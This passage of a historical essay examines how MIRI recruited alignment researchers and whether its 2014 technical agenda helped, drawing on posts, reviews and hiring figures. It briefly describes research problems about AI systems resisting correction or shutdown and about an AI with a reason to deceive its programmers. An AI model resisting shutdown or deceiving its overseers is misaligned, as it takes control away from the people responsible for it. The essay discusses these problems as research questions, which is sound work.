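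Leo Gao, another researcher, questioned whether anyone can tell in advance which work is streetlighting. He recalled that language researchers had long dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching. He also said that many academics disliked the early language model GPT-2, and that almost nobody noticed an important paper on how models improve with scale. He thought interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models, might likewise prove to be a real first step or a dead end. Wentworth largely agreed about interpretability, and said it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times more time than it seemed to have. Gao's examples are a reason not to rely on a few people's judgement, and equally a reason not to rely on an agenda whose contents those people choose.

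Another commenter pointed out that theorists disagree about what the hard parts are, and that their lists of core problems all differ. In the commenter's view, most of these lists must therefore be wrong, and a researcher can waste as much time persisting with a doomed hard problem as with an irrelevant easy one.

One reader mostly accepted Wentworth's diagnosis but still wanted something written. This reader thought the explanations of the core difficulties were acceptable but so scattered that only dedicated people with a lot of time and good taste would find them, and that a good course should collect the best ones and fill the gaps. Other commenters wanted researchers to publish their failures, so that newcomers would hear from Alice as well as Bob.

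LessWrong readers reviewed the post about a year later and were still divided. One reviewer marked it down and called much of the alleged streetlighting a sensible preference for tractable problems. Another found the proposal to "recruit smarter people" uninteresting. A third marked the post up for its account of recruitment and of turning away from hard problems, but thought that people could do great alignment work by following their curiosity without aiming at the whole problem. Muehlhauser's experience with MIRI's workshops had been the opposite. But the reviewer's claim covered only people with well-developed curiosity and research taste, and such taste is scarce according to the people argument.

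### Whether the ability is innate, learned or waiting for interest

People who make this argument agree that an agenda cannot replace able researchers, but they differ on why such researchers are rare. How an agenda is useful depends on which explanation is right.

Some think the ability is largely innate. Muehlhauser came closest to this view in *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (Muehlhauser, 2012), where he wanted recruits with the mathematical ability of International Mathematical Olympiad medalists. They also had to be altruistic, trustworthy, hard-working, unusually rational and committed to reducing AI risk, and he thought almost no such people might exist. He considered mathematical ability the most fixed of these traits, so he planned to find people who had it, train them in AI risk and rationality, keep the few who became committed, and try out the best for three months.

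If he was right, publishing an agenda can't turn people into researchers, but it may still help the institute find people who can already do the work. A gold medallist who commented on Muehlhauser's post said that in the 20 years since the competition, nobody had called or written to offer a project that needed mathematical talent. A public list of problems could reach some such people cheaply. It would also test them, because the institute could see who solved any of the problems. The problems would need to be really hard, and the institute should expect very few replies.

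Others think people can learn the ability, but only by working beside someone who has it. Fallenstein's weeks of practice at MIRI fit this account, as does computer security, which Yudkowsky described as a discipline that trains people to attack their own ideas. On this view, the supply of mentors limits the field's growth. If ten researchers can each take on three newcomers a year, the field gains at most 30, however many people read the agenda. The agenda can still improve the choice of those 30 and save their mentors some explaining. Wentworth only partly fits this account, since he stressed technical background over mentoring. He explained in the comments that he had chosen physics postdocs mainly for their extensive knowledge of applied mathematics and less for raw intelligence. People can learn much of that mathematics from textbooks, so a reading list might help his kind of recruit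 more than a list of open problems.

Karnofsky held that the ability to do the work is common among good academics and that interest is rare. This implies that MIRI should publish whatever makes able people care, which is barely an argument against agendas. Explaining the danger in terms they already accept would probably interest them more than a set of formal puzzles. Once they cared, they would criticise each other's proposals as researchers do in any other field, and MIRI would not need to teach them how.

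A physics PhD student who replied to Wentworth's post had much of what all these accounts ask for. The student had taken on several projects without the technical background and figured them out, had persuaded an institute to keep paying for the research, and believed that AI was going to kill everyone. The student still had no concrete research topic and asked what to do. One person recommended a fellowship, another advised thinking about minds from scratch and talking to other physicists, and several argued over whether MATS would help or would push the student towards easy work. A good agenda could have supplied a topic. The student expected to start having ideas after working on the problem with somebody for a while, and offered to be an underpaid assistant in the meantime.

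## What it costs to write an agenda down

An agenda might have given that student a topic, but the people who can write one are usually the few who understand the problems best, and they could spend the time on research instead. They may also worry that the document will embarrass their group, send newcomers after the wrong problems or help someone build a dangerous AI.

### Time and money

In his *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"*, Muehlhauser estimated that the document would take two months of Yudkowsky's time, 150 hours of his own and $40,000 for other contributors. He guessed that the whole team would be about ten people.

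The $40,000 would have covered the summer programme for gifted high-school students that Muehlhauser also wanted, with about $10,000 left over. His own 150 hours were almost four weeks of full-time work by the head of the institute. The value of Yudkowsky's two months is harder to judge. He did most of the institute's research on Friendly AI, so the obvious alternative was more research. But he had already spent much of the previous several years blogging and writing a book about rationality, partly to recruit a larger team, and one LessWrong commenter pointed out that this had not yet produced any full-time researchers. Two months seems a short time to spend on a document for people who were already persuaded, compared with those years.

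Muehlhauser could be reluctant to write things up himself. When commenters asked him to publish the institute's strategic thinking, he answered that he would learn more from an hour with Christiano and an hour with the philosopher Nick Bostrom than from four hours of writing for casual readers. One commenter thought he was overestimating the work, since he could write as he would talk to Christiano and let readers fill in the gaps for each other. Informal discussions of decision theory on LessWrong had worked this way, and some of the people they interested had become the institute's research associates. Muehlhauser replied that decision theory was different because people could see results. That is a fair point about strategy, but it makes informal posts look like a good way to publish technical problems, with far less work than a ten-person academic rewrite.

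Some of the writing time also counts as research. Soares (2018) wrote in *2018 Update* that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle". He also said that writing MIRI's paper on logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, had made the researchers who wrote it less confused. He still concluded that MIRI would progress faster if its researchers did less explaining. Perhaps writing helps most once an idea is nearly clear and is mostly a distraction before then.

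### Danger

Muehlhauser's proposal covered only part of the institute's agenda. He thought much of the rest should stay secret, for the same reasons one might keep the DNA of a synthesised supervirus secret.

The worry came from Yudkowsky's view that building a Friendly AI mostly requires a rigorous understanding of AI in general, and much less knowledge specific to friendliness. If he was right, progress on the agenda would also help people who didn't care about safety. He had the same worry in 2013 about Karnofsky's idea of a large academic field.

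The critic who had asked for taskification in 2010 thought such secrecy "highly dubious" for three reasons. The study of general AI seemed primitive, the institute seemed unable to build the first such AI by itself, and research on friendliness seemed unlikely to speed up unfriendly AI by much. The second reason is the most relevant to recruitment, because a group that can't do the work alone needs outsiders who know what the problems are. Soares gave some support to the third reason eight years later, when he wrote that machine-learning researchers were not using logical induction or MIRI's decision theory, and that MIRI had never meant them to.

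The supervirus comparison suits results better than questions. A DNA sequence gives someone most of what they need to make the virus, but someone who reads an open problem still has to solve it, though the question itself can be a hint. *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018) opened a LessWrong discussion of Soares's post, where one commenter said biosecurity has a similar problem, in that people avoid talking publicly about how to prevent certain dangers because bad actors might then look into them.

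It is also hard to know which questions are safe to publish. Muehlhauser presumably thought his five sample problems were, but one reader objected to formally defining a utility function over things in the real world. He thought existing approaches were safe because they didn't do this, and that succeeding at it would be a step towards a "robot apocalypse", though he doubted the institute would succeed.

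Soares explained the uncertainty with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound to show how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so anyone who discovered it could publish it without speeding up AI. Probability theory was central to the discovery of machine-learning methods that can recognise a cat in a picture, although it can't do this by itself. Soares couldn't tell which example MIRI's insights would resemble, and thought it might take years to find out, so he favoured delaying publication. He thought the risk was smaller if advanced AI was close, because MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence it.

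This argument supports holding back solutions much more strongly than holding back an agenda. Researchers writing an agenda can leave out a question that worries them and still give newcomers plenty to do. MIRI did something similar when it kept its 2014 agenda public after it stopped publishing most new results.

### Reputation

The Visiting Fellow who told LessWrong in 2010 about the lists of hundreds of problems was worried about publicity as well as danger. Readers would easily confuse the fellows' work with the institute's, so publishing less gave the fellows fewer chances to embarrass the institute.

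Saying this in public was embarrassing too. One commenter asked "How dumb would you have to be?" and said he wanted to beat his head against a wall. He later explained that the words "dangerous" and "security precautions" had provoked him, and he was friendlier once the fellow explained how rough the lists were. The fellow posted some of his own ideas on a blog that day, and the angry commenter thanked him for the link. The critic added that a public record of the fellows' work would probably make the institute more credible.

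Muehlhauser feared more generally that readers without the background would think he sounded crazy. He cited the cartoonist Scott Adams, who found that some readers would give up *Dilbert* over one blog post they disliked, even after nine they had enjoyed. Some replies to the open-problems proposal were of this kind. One reader thought the introduction to Muehlhauser's preview was arrogant because it seemed to compare Yudkowsky with the mathematicians Henri Poincaré and David Hilbert. Another doubted that Muehlhauser knew what Solomonoff induction was. An editor could have quickly removed the comparison, and a technical co-author could have addressed the doubt.

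The institute's silence hurt it more with academics, the readers a technical agenda most needed to impress. In the discussion where Muehlhauser brought up Adams, someone told him that essentially no academics believed the institute was doing high-quality research. A defender of the institute replied that the philosopher David Chalmers considered its decision theory a major advance, but was frustrated that the institute hadn't done more to communicate the work to academic philosophers.

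### Narrowing and ageing

A list can include only problems that someone knows how to state, so it tends to favour those that are easy to state. This could reinforce the drift towards easy work that Wentworth complained about. In 2013, nobody in the room could state Steinhardt's favourite problem precisely, and a strict list of open problems would have left it out.

A list can also fix a field's ideas too early. Soares admitted in 2018 that he was still too confused to name part of the alignment problem, and newcomers who start from a confused statement of it may assume that the statement defines the subject. In the discussion Bensinger opened, Ben Pace quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck on contemporaries who had seemed more brilliant than he was. Most of them did fine work within a framework others had set, and Grothendieck thought they had not influenced mathematics deeply.

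Soares thought outsiders could wait until MIRI's ideas were clearer. He compared the institute's research to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell reduced hundreds of pages on electromagnetism to a few equations. But by Soares's own account, Maxwell did this by reading Faraday's work, which he couldn't have done if Faraday had kept it private. The example therefore supports publishing rough work for the few people who will struggle through it.

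The better remedy for narrowing is probably several agendas. Another commenter under Bensinger's post mentioned that NASA sometimes has three teams write the same software independently and takes the majority vote, because the teams are unlikely to make the same mistake. Groups with different agendas are similarly unlikely to share every blind spot.

MIRI's own agendas have aged in several places. In November 2018 Soares mentioned that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of "tiling agents", a problem in the 2014 agenda about how an agent can approve successors like itself. A paper was promised in a footnote "soon. Or, at least, eventually." Until it appeared, a newcomer could spend months on a problem that MIRI had already solved, and couldn't check the solution.

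The categories changed as well. The 2014 agenda had six topics, but in MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), Scott Garrabrant sorted the institute's research into five areas. He then renamed "naturalized world-models" as "embedded world-models", and the institute added a note explaining the new name.

An agenda can recruit people to a subject that its sponsor later stops supporting, which harms them more than a change of names. MIRI wrote in its 2024 strategy update that it had focused on the agent foundations work from 2013 and then moved its main effort to engineering-heavy research in 2017. This was about three years after it published the agenda, less time than many people need for a doctorate. The older work continued, but in the comments under a June 2024 newsletter from MIRI (2024), someone involved in the field complained that it still had no institutional home. A new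 network for this research had applied for funding on behalf of several former MIRI members but had received only a relatively small amount.

Outdated documents can still be useful. By 2013, Yudkowsky had rejected the design in *Creating Friendly AI*, but the philosopher Evan Williams had named the document as one of three inspirations for his dissertation, alongside books by John Stuart Mill and John Rawls. Williams evidently didn't need the design to be right, but someone who wants to solve a listed problem needs to know whether it is still open. The authors can add a dated note saying whether it is.

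### Recruiting for research that MIRI kept private

In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that staff would keep most results inside the institute unless they explicitly decided to release them. The policy mainly affected a programme begun in 2017, in which researchers and engineers wrote software to test ideas about transparent, controllable foundations for AI.

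Besides danger and the time that explaining takes, Soares was concerned that staff who expected to publish would flinch away from ideas that might also help build AI, possibly including the best ones. At MIRI retreats where everyone agreed to share nothing, people reported thinking more freely. Soares also doubted that outsiders would lose much, because people who had read MIRI's papers often badly misunderstood why MIRI did the work.

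Soares expected substantial drawbacks from sharing less, and the first he listed was "a harder time attracting and evaluating new researchers". A group that shares less has fewer chances to try working with people. Pace thought the policy sensible for research but "a very bad strategy" for building a field. Another commenter, Donald Hobson, noted that Soares had left out trainees. He argued that a bright young person who might join MIRI in five years would be reading its work now to find out whether they could do it, and would arrive having thought about the right questions for years. He suggested posting rough notes once they seemed safe, because dedicated people would read them anyway. A student planning a dissertation on a related subject feared spending it rediscovering what MIRI already knew.

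Soares wanted recruits with the ability of a high-end Google programmer, who thought naturally in mathematics or code and took the problem seriously. He did not ask for a doctorate or any research experience. To find such people, MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills, ran workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists. From February 2018 they held about nine a year, each lasting four and a half days with around 15 participants. Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI computer scientist who also recruited, invited people he thought were probably above MIRI's technical hiring bar. The workshops offered roughly 135 places a year, though some people came several times and many had no plan to work at MIRI.

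One participant, a former postdoctoral researcher in logic and automata theory from France, later wrote on LessWrong about applying for an internship in 2019, after seeing Shlegeris encourage software engineers to apply. He took a programming quiz, had two interviews and completed a well-paid 14-hour programming task. MIRI then flew him to a workshop in California. He had skimmed its published work but never found enough detail to imagine how to start implementing any of it. After the workshop he still didn't know what a person could concretely do about AI safety, or what MIRI would have him do. When he asked, a staff member suggested reading the problems on the AI Alignment Forum, a public website, and writing down his ideas. Shlegeris turned him down about half a week after the workshop.

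Shlegeris replied under the post that the candidate was really smart and a good programmer, but had less background in AI safety than many people MIRI considered. Before the workshop, Shlegeris had guessed that this would rule out hiring him immediately, and had invited him as a gamble. The candidate answered that he would have liked to know this beforehand.

A detailed account of the private research might have told him what the job was, and a list of what MIRI expected him to know would have let him prepare. But he also told the staff he doubted that the risk was as high as they believed. He was still at the second step of recruitment, deciding whether the field was worthwhile, and a list of technical problems would probably not have changed his mind.

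Another applicant did get a written list of ways to impress Shlegeris. In *Is MIRI actually hiring and does Buck Shlegeris still work* (2021), a programmer recalled applying in February 2020, passing the quiz "particularly well" and being turned down anyway, after which Shlegeris gave him the list. The applicant worked through eight chapters of exercises in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and Shlegeris was impressed. Two months later, Shlegeris told him that MIRI had stopped hiring because of the pandemic. The list gave a stranger a task and MIRI some evidence of his ability, as an agenda might, but only someone who had already applied could see it.

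MIRI hired more slowly than it had hoped. In a fundraising post, it reported gaining two research staff towards a goal of ten for 2018 and 2019. Shlegeris said in November 2018 that he would hire dozens of engineers if he could, and expected to hire about ten in the next year. A year later he counted about five hires. He explained that he had come to think MIRI needed better programmers than he had first assumed. He had lost one strong candidate who preferred a comfortable, well-paid job, and another who thought advanced AI was too far away to be urgent.

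These numbers don't show how many recruits MIRI lost because of its secrecy. MIRI changed the kind of person it wanted at about the same time, and nobody can compare its hiring with that of a similar institute that published everything. MIRI's 2014 agenda also remained public throughout these years, and Soares recommended it in the same post, along with a newer introduction to the same problems. The five engineers show that a group can hire some capable people without telling the public what they will work on, if it devotes a lot of resources to workshops and personal attention. Hobson's trainees would not appear in the figures for several years, if at all.

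In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the private research had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, and he did not mention a shortage of recruits. Some staff left. The workshops for computer scientists also stopped, partly because of the pandemic but mainly because MIRI no longer had a programme to hire for.

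Five years later, a MIRI employee gave a personal view of the institute's record in the comments on its fundraising post (MIRI, 2025). The employee called the agent foundations work, much of it public, a "slam dunk" and said its ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agency. The employee thought the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. Outsiders could use the public work however MIRI's plans turned out, but most of the private work was of no use to them, even as a record of what had failed.

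By then MIRI had published a new agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which lists research questions under four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI. The announcement came with a job advertisement.

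## What happened at MIRI before and after it published an agenda

MIRI had no public technical agenda until the end of 2014, so its hiring before and after then allows a rough comparison. MIRI's *2013 in Review* lists one full-time researcher, Yudkowsky, at the end of that year. In *2015 in review*, Malo Bourgon (2016) counted three before that year's hiring and six after it. The team tripled in the year before the agenda came out and doubled in the year after. These numbers are too small to settle anything, but so few people joined that we can look at how each of them came to MIRI.

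### Recruiting without an agenda, 2010 to 2012

In March 2010 the institute held a workshop on decision theory. Yudkowsky, Wei Dai, Stuart Armstrong, Gary Drescher and Anna Salamon attended, and about a dozen others came for some of the discussions. The workshop led to a mailing list. Muehlhauser wrote in his review of 2013 that much of the recent progress on the institute's preferred kind of decision theory had come from this list, mostly from people who didn't work for the institute, such as Dai and Armstrong.

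These people had no agenda to work from, but they could read what Yudkowsky had written about his own decision theory in 2009 and 2010. Much of the later work took place on LessWrong. The episode suggests that a few able people don't need a formal agenda if they share a problem and have a place to discuss it.

By 2012 Muehlhauser was recruiting more deliberately. He believed a surprisingly large share of people in mathematics and computer science departments read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, so the institute planned to print the opening chapters cheaply in Taiwan and hand them out in leading departments. It also planned to post copies of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an academic collection, to promising students. Like the summer programme and the network of personal contacts, these plans were meant to make people notice the field and take it seriously, but they didn't give anyone a problem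 to solve.

A commenter on *Reaching young math/compsci talent* suggested a reading syllabus for people considering work on Friendly AI. The commenter guessed that Yudkowsky could write one in an hour and that it might do as much good as the summer programme. The institute published its course list the following March.

### Workshops, a course list and four open problems in 2013

MIRI held five workshops in 2013. The April workshop lasted three weeks and had 12 participants, though only 5 stayed throughout. The staff wanted to try as many problems with as many people as possible, to find out quickly which problems they could make progress on and who was likely to contribute later. The other workshops lasted a week each and had between 8 and 13 participants. Altogether 35 researchers took part, of whom 15 had doctorates and 3 held faculty posts. Almost all were under 30, and Muehlhauser concluded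 that MIRI needed to attract more experienced people.

About a dozen people contacted MIRI about the course list between March and the end of the year. Muehlhauser thought the list's influence was much wider, because supporters told him they routinely sent smart young acquaintances to it. The page also had more unique views than MIRI's donation page, which was linked from every page of the site. These views show that many people wondered what to study, but not how many went on to study it.

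Muehlhauser reported that MIRI received 227 workshop applications between June 2013, when the application page went live, and the end of the year, not counting spam and people who were clearly incapable of mathematical research. Staff were still processing 47 of them. They had judged 60 applicants promising, and 23 of those attended a workshop in 2013. MIRI had previously had little or no contact with about half of the 23.

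Staff had finished with 180 applications and found a third of the applicants promising. Of these, 38% attended a workshop within the year. In seven months MIRI, a very small institute, had found about a dozen promising people it hardly knew. That is a good result, and it counts against the idea that everyone suitable was already in MIRI's circle.

However, the figures measure the appeal of a workshop and a web page. The agenda did not exist yet, and the page offered time with MIRI's researchers. People could apply without having read any open problems, because every workshop opened with a day or two of tutorials on the problems it would cover. Applicants who had "little or no contact" with MIRI were not necessarily new to the subject, since someone could read LessWrong for years without writing to the staff. MIRI also published its long paper on the Löbian obstacle in June, so some applicants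 may have come because of a written problem, but Muehlhauser did not report what prompted them to apply.

He did report on the writing. By his count MIRI produced four written descriptions of open problems in 2013:

- Alex Altair, then a MIRI researcher, compared decision algorithms in a short paper in April.
- Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the "tiling agents" problem, which includes the Löbian obstacle.
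- Patrick LaVictoire and co-authors described how programs that can read each other's code might cooperate.
- Robby Bensinger and others began a series of LessWrong posts on naturalized induction, the problem of how an agent can learn about a world that contains it.

The tiling paper was about 20,000 words long and aimed at "mathematicians or the highly mathematically literate", according to the announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. It took about two months of researchers' time. In 2012 Muehlhauser had budgeted the same amount of Yudkowsky's time for the entire open-problems document. The comparison is a little unfair, because the paper included new results from the April workshop, but he had still badly underestimated the job.

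MIRI then tried a less demanding method. Yudkowsky shared his thoughts on naturalized induction with a Facebook group, much as he had told the October meeting he might, and Bensinger's team turned them into posts. The posts combined equations with cartoons of laptops dropping anvils on their own heads.

The workshops and problem descriptions had introduced many new researchers to the subject, but he said this "didn't lead to as much independent Friendly AI work" as he had hoped. He blamed the researchers' motives, which he had also discussed with Steinhardt, and the way MIRI wrote. The top researchers he most wanted to work with mainly complained that the work was not formal enough, or that understanding it took more effort than they were willing to make. These complaints suggest that at least some of them would not work happily from plain English, although Amodei had expected such people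 to.

One exchange on LessWrong supports the agenda argument better than Muehlhauser's review does. In a discussion of the tiling work, a commenter worried that interested people would leave for work that felt more real. One person had apparently done so and regretted it. Someone replied that two years earlier nobody could have helped this person contribute to MIRI's technical research programme, because there wasn't one. Another participant still doubted that problems in mathematical logic were a good way to get people working on Friendly AI.

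### How Fallenstein and Soares came in

In March 2014 MIRI (2014) announced its first two hires from the workshops, Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares. They later wrote the agenda, so it cannot have been a reason they joined, but other documents partly influenced their decision.

Muehlhauser (2013), in *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, introduced Fallenstein as a Bristol University researcher who built mathematical models of human and animal behaviour. Fallenstein had a mathematics degree from Vienna and studied logic, decision algorithms and AI forecasting as a hobby. Fallenstein's approach to the Löbian obstacle was one of the three lines of work that made the most progress at the April 2013 workshop. Yudkowsky had brought a draft of the tiling paper there, so Fallenstein worked on a problem that someone had written down, but with its author in the room.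 Muehlhauser wrote that Fallenstein was also already fairly familiar with the year's open problems before the tutorials. MIRI hired Fallenstein after four workshops.

A document probably did little to help Fallenstein become able to do the work. It may have helped Fallenstein find a first task, if Fallenstein learned of the obstacle from something Yudkowsky had written earlier, but neither MIRI's announcement nor Muehlhauser's introduction covers how Fallenstein came across it.

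Soares (2014) explained in *On saving the world* that he had spent years designing better systems of government and was building a website about clear thinking when LessWrong kept turning up in his research. He has recalled that news of the Harry Potter novel in late 2012 reminded him why the site seemed familiar, so Muehlhauser's favourite recruiting tool had a small part in bringing in a future director of MIRI. The Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning, changed his mind. He distrusted his reaction, spent many months checking the argument, and agreed with MIRI's conclusions by July 2013.

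He started studying only after that. In *The mechanics of my recent productivity* (Soares, 2014), he estimated that he spent slightly under 500 hours on it between 11 August and 12 December, while working as a programmer at Google. He read from seven textbooks and finished five, though he later thought two of them had little to do with MIRI's research. He also studied several of MIRI's papers and wrote summaries of two, including the tiling paper.

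MIRI invited him to the first two days of its December workshop and said he could stay longer if things went well. He stayed and helped Fallenstein find a result about tiling agents. MIRI then made him a research associate, which at the time meant an unpaid collaborator. He became a full-time researcher on 1 April 2014.

The course list mattered most at the fourth step, becoming able to contribute. Muehlhauser wrote that Soares could not have attended a workshop in 2013 without first studying several of the books on the list. Soares had a computer science degree and a talent for mathematics, and might have found suitable textbooks on his own, but probably not in time for December.

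His case is also the best evidence from this period that a written problem helps. He read about tiling agents in a published paper, summarized it, and made his first contribution on the same subject six months after the paper came out. But MIRI chose the topic of the workshop, and he worked on it with someone who had thought about it for much longer. He was already persuaded and donating to MIRI when he opened the first textbook, and, as he put it, he had successfully signalled his competence and drive "to the right people".

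It is therefore hard to guess what he would have done without the list or the paper. He would surely have wanted to help, but he might have stayed at Google and continued to donate, which was still his plan when he wrote the post.

### The agenda of December 2014

Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that were tractable, uncrowded, focused, and unsafe to leave to later AI systems. Uncrowded problems were ones that few people were working on and that ordinary AI research might not solve. Focused problems were ones whose solutions would help people build aligned systems in particular, not just powerful ones. People could leave computer vision to an automated engineer, even if its own vision started out poor, but they should not ask an AI with a reason to deceive its programmers to work out how to remove that reason.

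These criteria have opposing effects on recruitment. A newcomer can start on a tractable problem, but hardly anybody has trained for an uncrowded one, so almost every recruit has to spend months preparing, as Soares did. The agenda also left out program verification, and with it people who already had training in related work.

Its six topics were:

- **Realistic world-models:** how an agent can learn about and act in a world that it is part of.
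- **Decision theory:** how to identify the best available action, even when others can predict or copy the agent's reasoning.
- **Logical uncertainty:** how to reason about things that follow from what one knows but that one hasn't had time to work out.
- **Vingean reflection:** how an agent can reason reliably about a smarter successor when it can't foresee everything the successor will do.
- **Error-tolerant design:** how to build an agent that doesn't resist correction or shutdown.
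- **Value specification:** how a system can learn what people want when nobody can write it all down.

Within these topics, Soares and Fallenstein set out 14 technical problems and one philosophical one, each with a pointer to further reading. Few are open problems in the strict sense. One is to find a "satisfactory" way to assign initial probabilities to logical statements, but Soares and Fallenstein admit that it isn't clear which properties would make an assignment satisfactory. A newcomer could work on this for a year and still disagree with MIRI about whether they had solved it.

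Soares and Fallenstein give a clearer and much more detailed account of the shutdown button than Yudkowsky and Steinhardt had been able to agree on in October 2013. They ask for preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses the button, without giving it any reason to cause or prevent the press. They also mention a partial solution by Armstrong and say that it isn't fully satisfactory.

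The agenda took a lot of work. In the introduction reprinted in *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI executive director Nate Soares*, Soares said he had written a dozen papers in his first year or so, six of them for the agenda. MIRI prepared the papers for the Puerto Rico conference the next month, where Soares would meet leading AI researchers, so newcomers were not the main audience. The main paper ends with a "call to arms" for people to work on alignment, whether or not they follow MIRI's own path.

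### Who joined afterwards

According to MIRI's own accounts, it hired four research fellows in 2015. Bourgon said in a public Q&A that two more had signed on by October 2016 (MIRI, 2016).

| Researcher | Earliest contact mentioned | Joined | Route that MIRI credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrick LaVictoire | April 2013 workshop | March 2015 | None given |
| Jessica Taylor | None given | August 2015 | None given |
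| Andrew Critch | None given | September 2015 | None given |
| Scott Garrabrant | First workshop of 2015 | December 2015 | Summer workshops and fellows programme |
| Mihály Bárász | November 2012 workshop | Signed on by October 2016 | Summer workshops and fellows programme |
| Abram Demski | July 2013 workshop | Signed on by October 2016 | None given |

LaVictoire, Bárász and Demski had all worked with MIRI at least a year before the agenda came out, so it did not introduce them to the field. Soares and Fallenstein cite work by all three. Demski had published on logical uncertainty in 2012, and the agenda presents a 2014 paper by Bárász, LaVictoire and others as a promising start on decision theory. The agenda may have helped persuade them to take jobs, but it partly described what they were already doing.

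This leaves Taylor, Critch and Garrabrant as researchers the agenda may have helped recruit. Taylor may have known MIRI's researchers before the agenda existed, because she co-wrote a 2015 paper that Bourgon listed as based on earlier work. Bourgon did not explain how she or Critch came to MIRI. In MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), Soares mentioned two researchers who had agreed to start in late summer, presumably Taylor and Critch, as a sign that the summer events were working. Bourgon later credited those events only with the offers to Garrabrant and Bárász. Neither Soares nor Bourgon credited the agenda with a hire.

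Garrabrant is the most favourable case for the view that publishing an agenda helps recruitment. He first appears in MIRI's account at a workshop in 2015, when the agenda was public. That year, Soares said he would be thrilled to see serious progress within five years on any of five big problems, including logical uncertainty. Within two years of MIRI writing that problem down, Garrabrant, a newcomer, had made the largest advance on it by developing logical induction. Soares counted this as serious progress on two of the five problems and perhaps three.

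The workshop is an equally good explanation, however. MIRI set up its six summer workshops of 2015 to introduce researchers to open problems, so the agenda probably supplied much of the material. But MIRI had taught open problems at workshops in 2013 without a research agenda. Garrabrant might have done the same work after a summer of tutorials and conversation, even if the agenda had not existed.

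Some evidence suggests that Garrabrant may also have come to MIRI through a local group. MIRI supported groups called MIRIx, which met to study or do research on its problems, and Bourgon counted 36 MIRIx events in 2015. MIRI (2016) reported in its August newsletter that Evan Lloyd had represented the Los Angeles group at a conference, where he presented a paper on logical uncertainty whose authors included Garrabrant and Demski. The paper had been online since October 2015, so people connected with a local group were producing research before Garrabrant joined the staff.

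A public agenda was probably most useful to these groups. MIRI paid for small things such as snacks, but it couldn't send a researcher to every meeting, and people meeting in someone's living room needed a text to study. The groups also gave members some of the company and criticism that a solitary reader lacks. MIRI told would-be organisers that it would notice anyone who did well.

Around this time, MIRI's hires always went through a period of looser involvement rather than going straight from reading to a job, and they usually had to attend a workshop. Staff advised people to test themselves by picking a problem from the research guide and seeing whether they could add an idea. Used this way, a public list of problems sorts people who are already curious about the work, which is valuable even if it attracts no one new.

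Several people contributed to MIRI's research without joining MIRI. Ramana Kumar at Cambridge worked with Fallenstein on a program that checks proofs about its own reasoning, which partly solved the Löbian obstacle. Jan Leike used a MIRI framework to solve a long-standing problem in game theory. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind wrote a paper with Armstrong on agents that people can safely interrupt. Orseau had co-written papers in 2011 and 2012 that Muehlhauser later listed as earlier work on naturalized induction, so he too had been working on problems similar to MIRI's before MIRI described them. All three could already do the research, as the people argument predicts, but an agenda could still have shown them where their skills applied.

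At the first workshop of 2015, Garrabrant proposed a conjecture about the lengths of proofs. He or others revised it, and Sam Eisenstat showed that both versions were false. The conjecture was informal but precise enough for someone else to refute, and it came out of a workshop discussion without anyone spending two months writing it up.

Bourgon reported that MIRI's progress under the agenda exceeded its expectations on logical uncertainty and naturalized induction, roughly met them on decision theory, Vingean reflection and value specification, and fell short on error tolerance, which includes the shutdown problem. He thought error tolerance might be less tractable than MIRI had believed. Even MIRI could not reliably predict which problems on its own agenda a newcomer would be able to solve.

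New researchers also changed the plan. Taylor led a second agenda, on machine learning, and from August 2016 half of the research team worked on it. Soares described this as a natural consequence of hiring people with their own perspectives. He said in the same question session that the ideal MIRI researcher has a view of the whole alignment problem and chooses work based on it. MIRI hired Soares before he wrote an agenda and Taylor before she led another, so it is easier to show that MIRI's recruits produced agendas than that publishing an agenda helped it recruit.

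### Open Philanthropy's assessment in 2016

In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, had its advisers and outside reviewers examine MIRI's research. According to Bensinger's summary in the question session, the advisers did not think that logical uncertainty, decision theory or Vingean reflection were likely to matter for safety. These are three of the agenda's six topics, and Garrabrant did his best-known work on one of them.

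One outside reviewer called Fallenstein and Kumar's work "an important milestone" towards analysing systems that partly understand themselves. Both the internal and the outside reviewers were unimpressed by a set of early results that led to logical induction, but Bensinger reported that Scott Aaronson, a prominent theoretical computer scientist, considered the finished theory important. This suggests that the reviewers may have undervalued the early results as mathematics. Aaronson's view doesn't answer the advisers' objection, because a result can be important in theory and have no bearing on safety.

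If the advisers were right, the agenda could have recruited very well and still done the field little good, because everyone it drew into decision theory would have been kept from more relevant work. MIRI's staff disagreed. Soares attributed much of the dispute to mathematical intuitions that neither side could state precisely. He also thought he had explained MIRI's reasoning badly to Open Philanthropy because he overestimated how many concepts they shared.

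That last admission is discouraging for anyone who hopes to recruit people by publishing an agenda. These readers had trouble even though the agenda had been public for well over a year and Soares could talk to them directly. A student who came across the paper alone would have had the same trouble and nobody to ask. Even so, Soares thought MIRI had probably spent too much time that year writing up results and research proposals.

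### A book, a conference and new money

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of machines much smarter than people, came out in the summer of 2014. Soares recalled that fewer than five people in the world were then working full-time on alignment. The Puerto Rico conference followed in January 2015, along with an open letter and a $10 million donation from Elon Musk for research grants. So about six months after the book came out, anyone newly interested in the subject could have been responding to the book, the conference, the letter, the money or MIRI's agenda.

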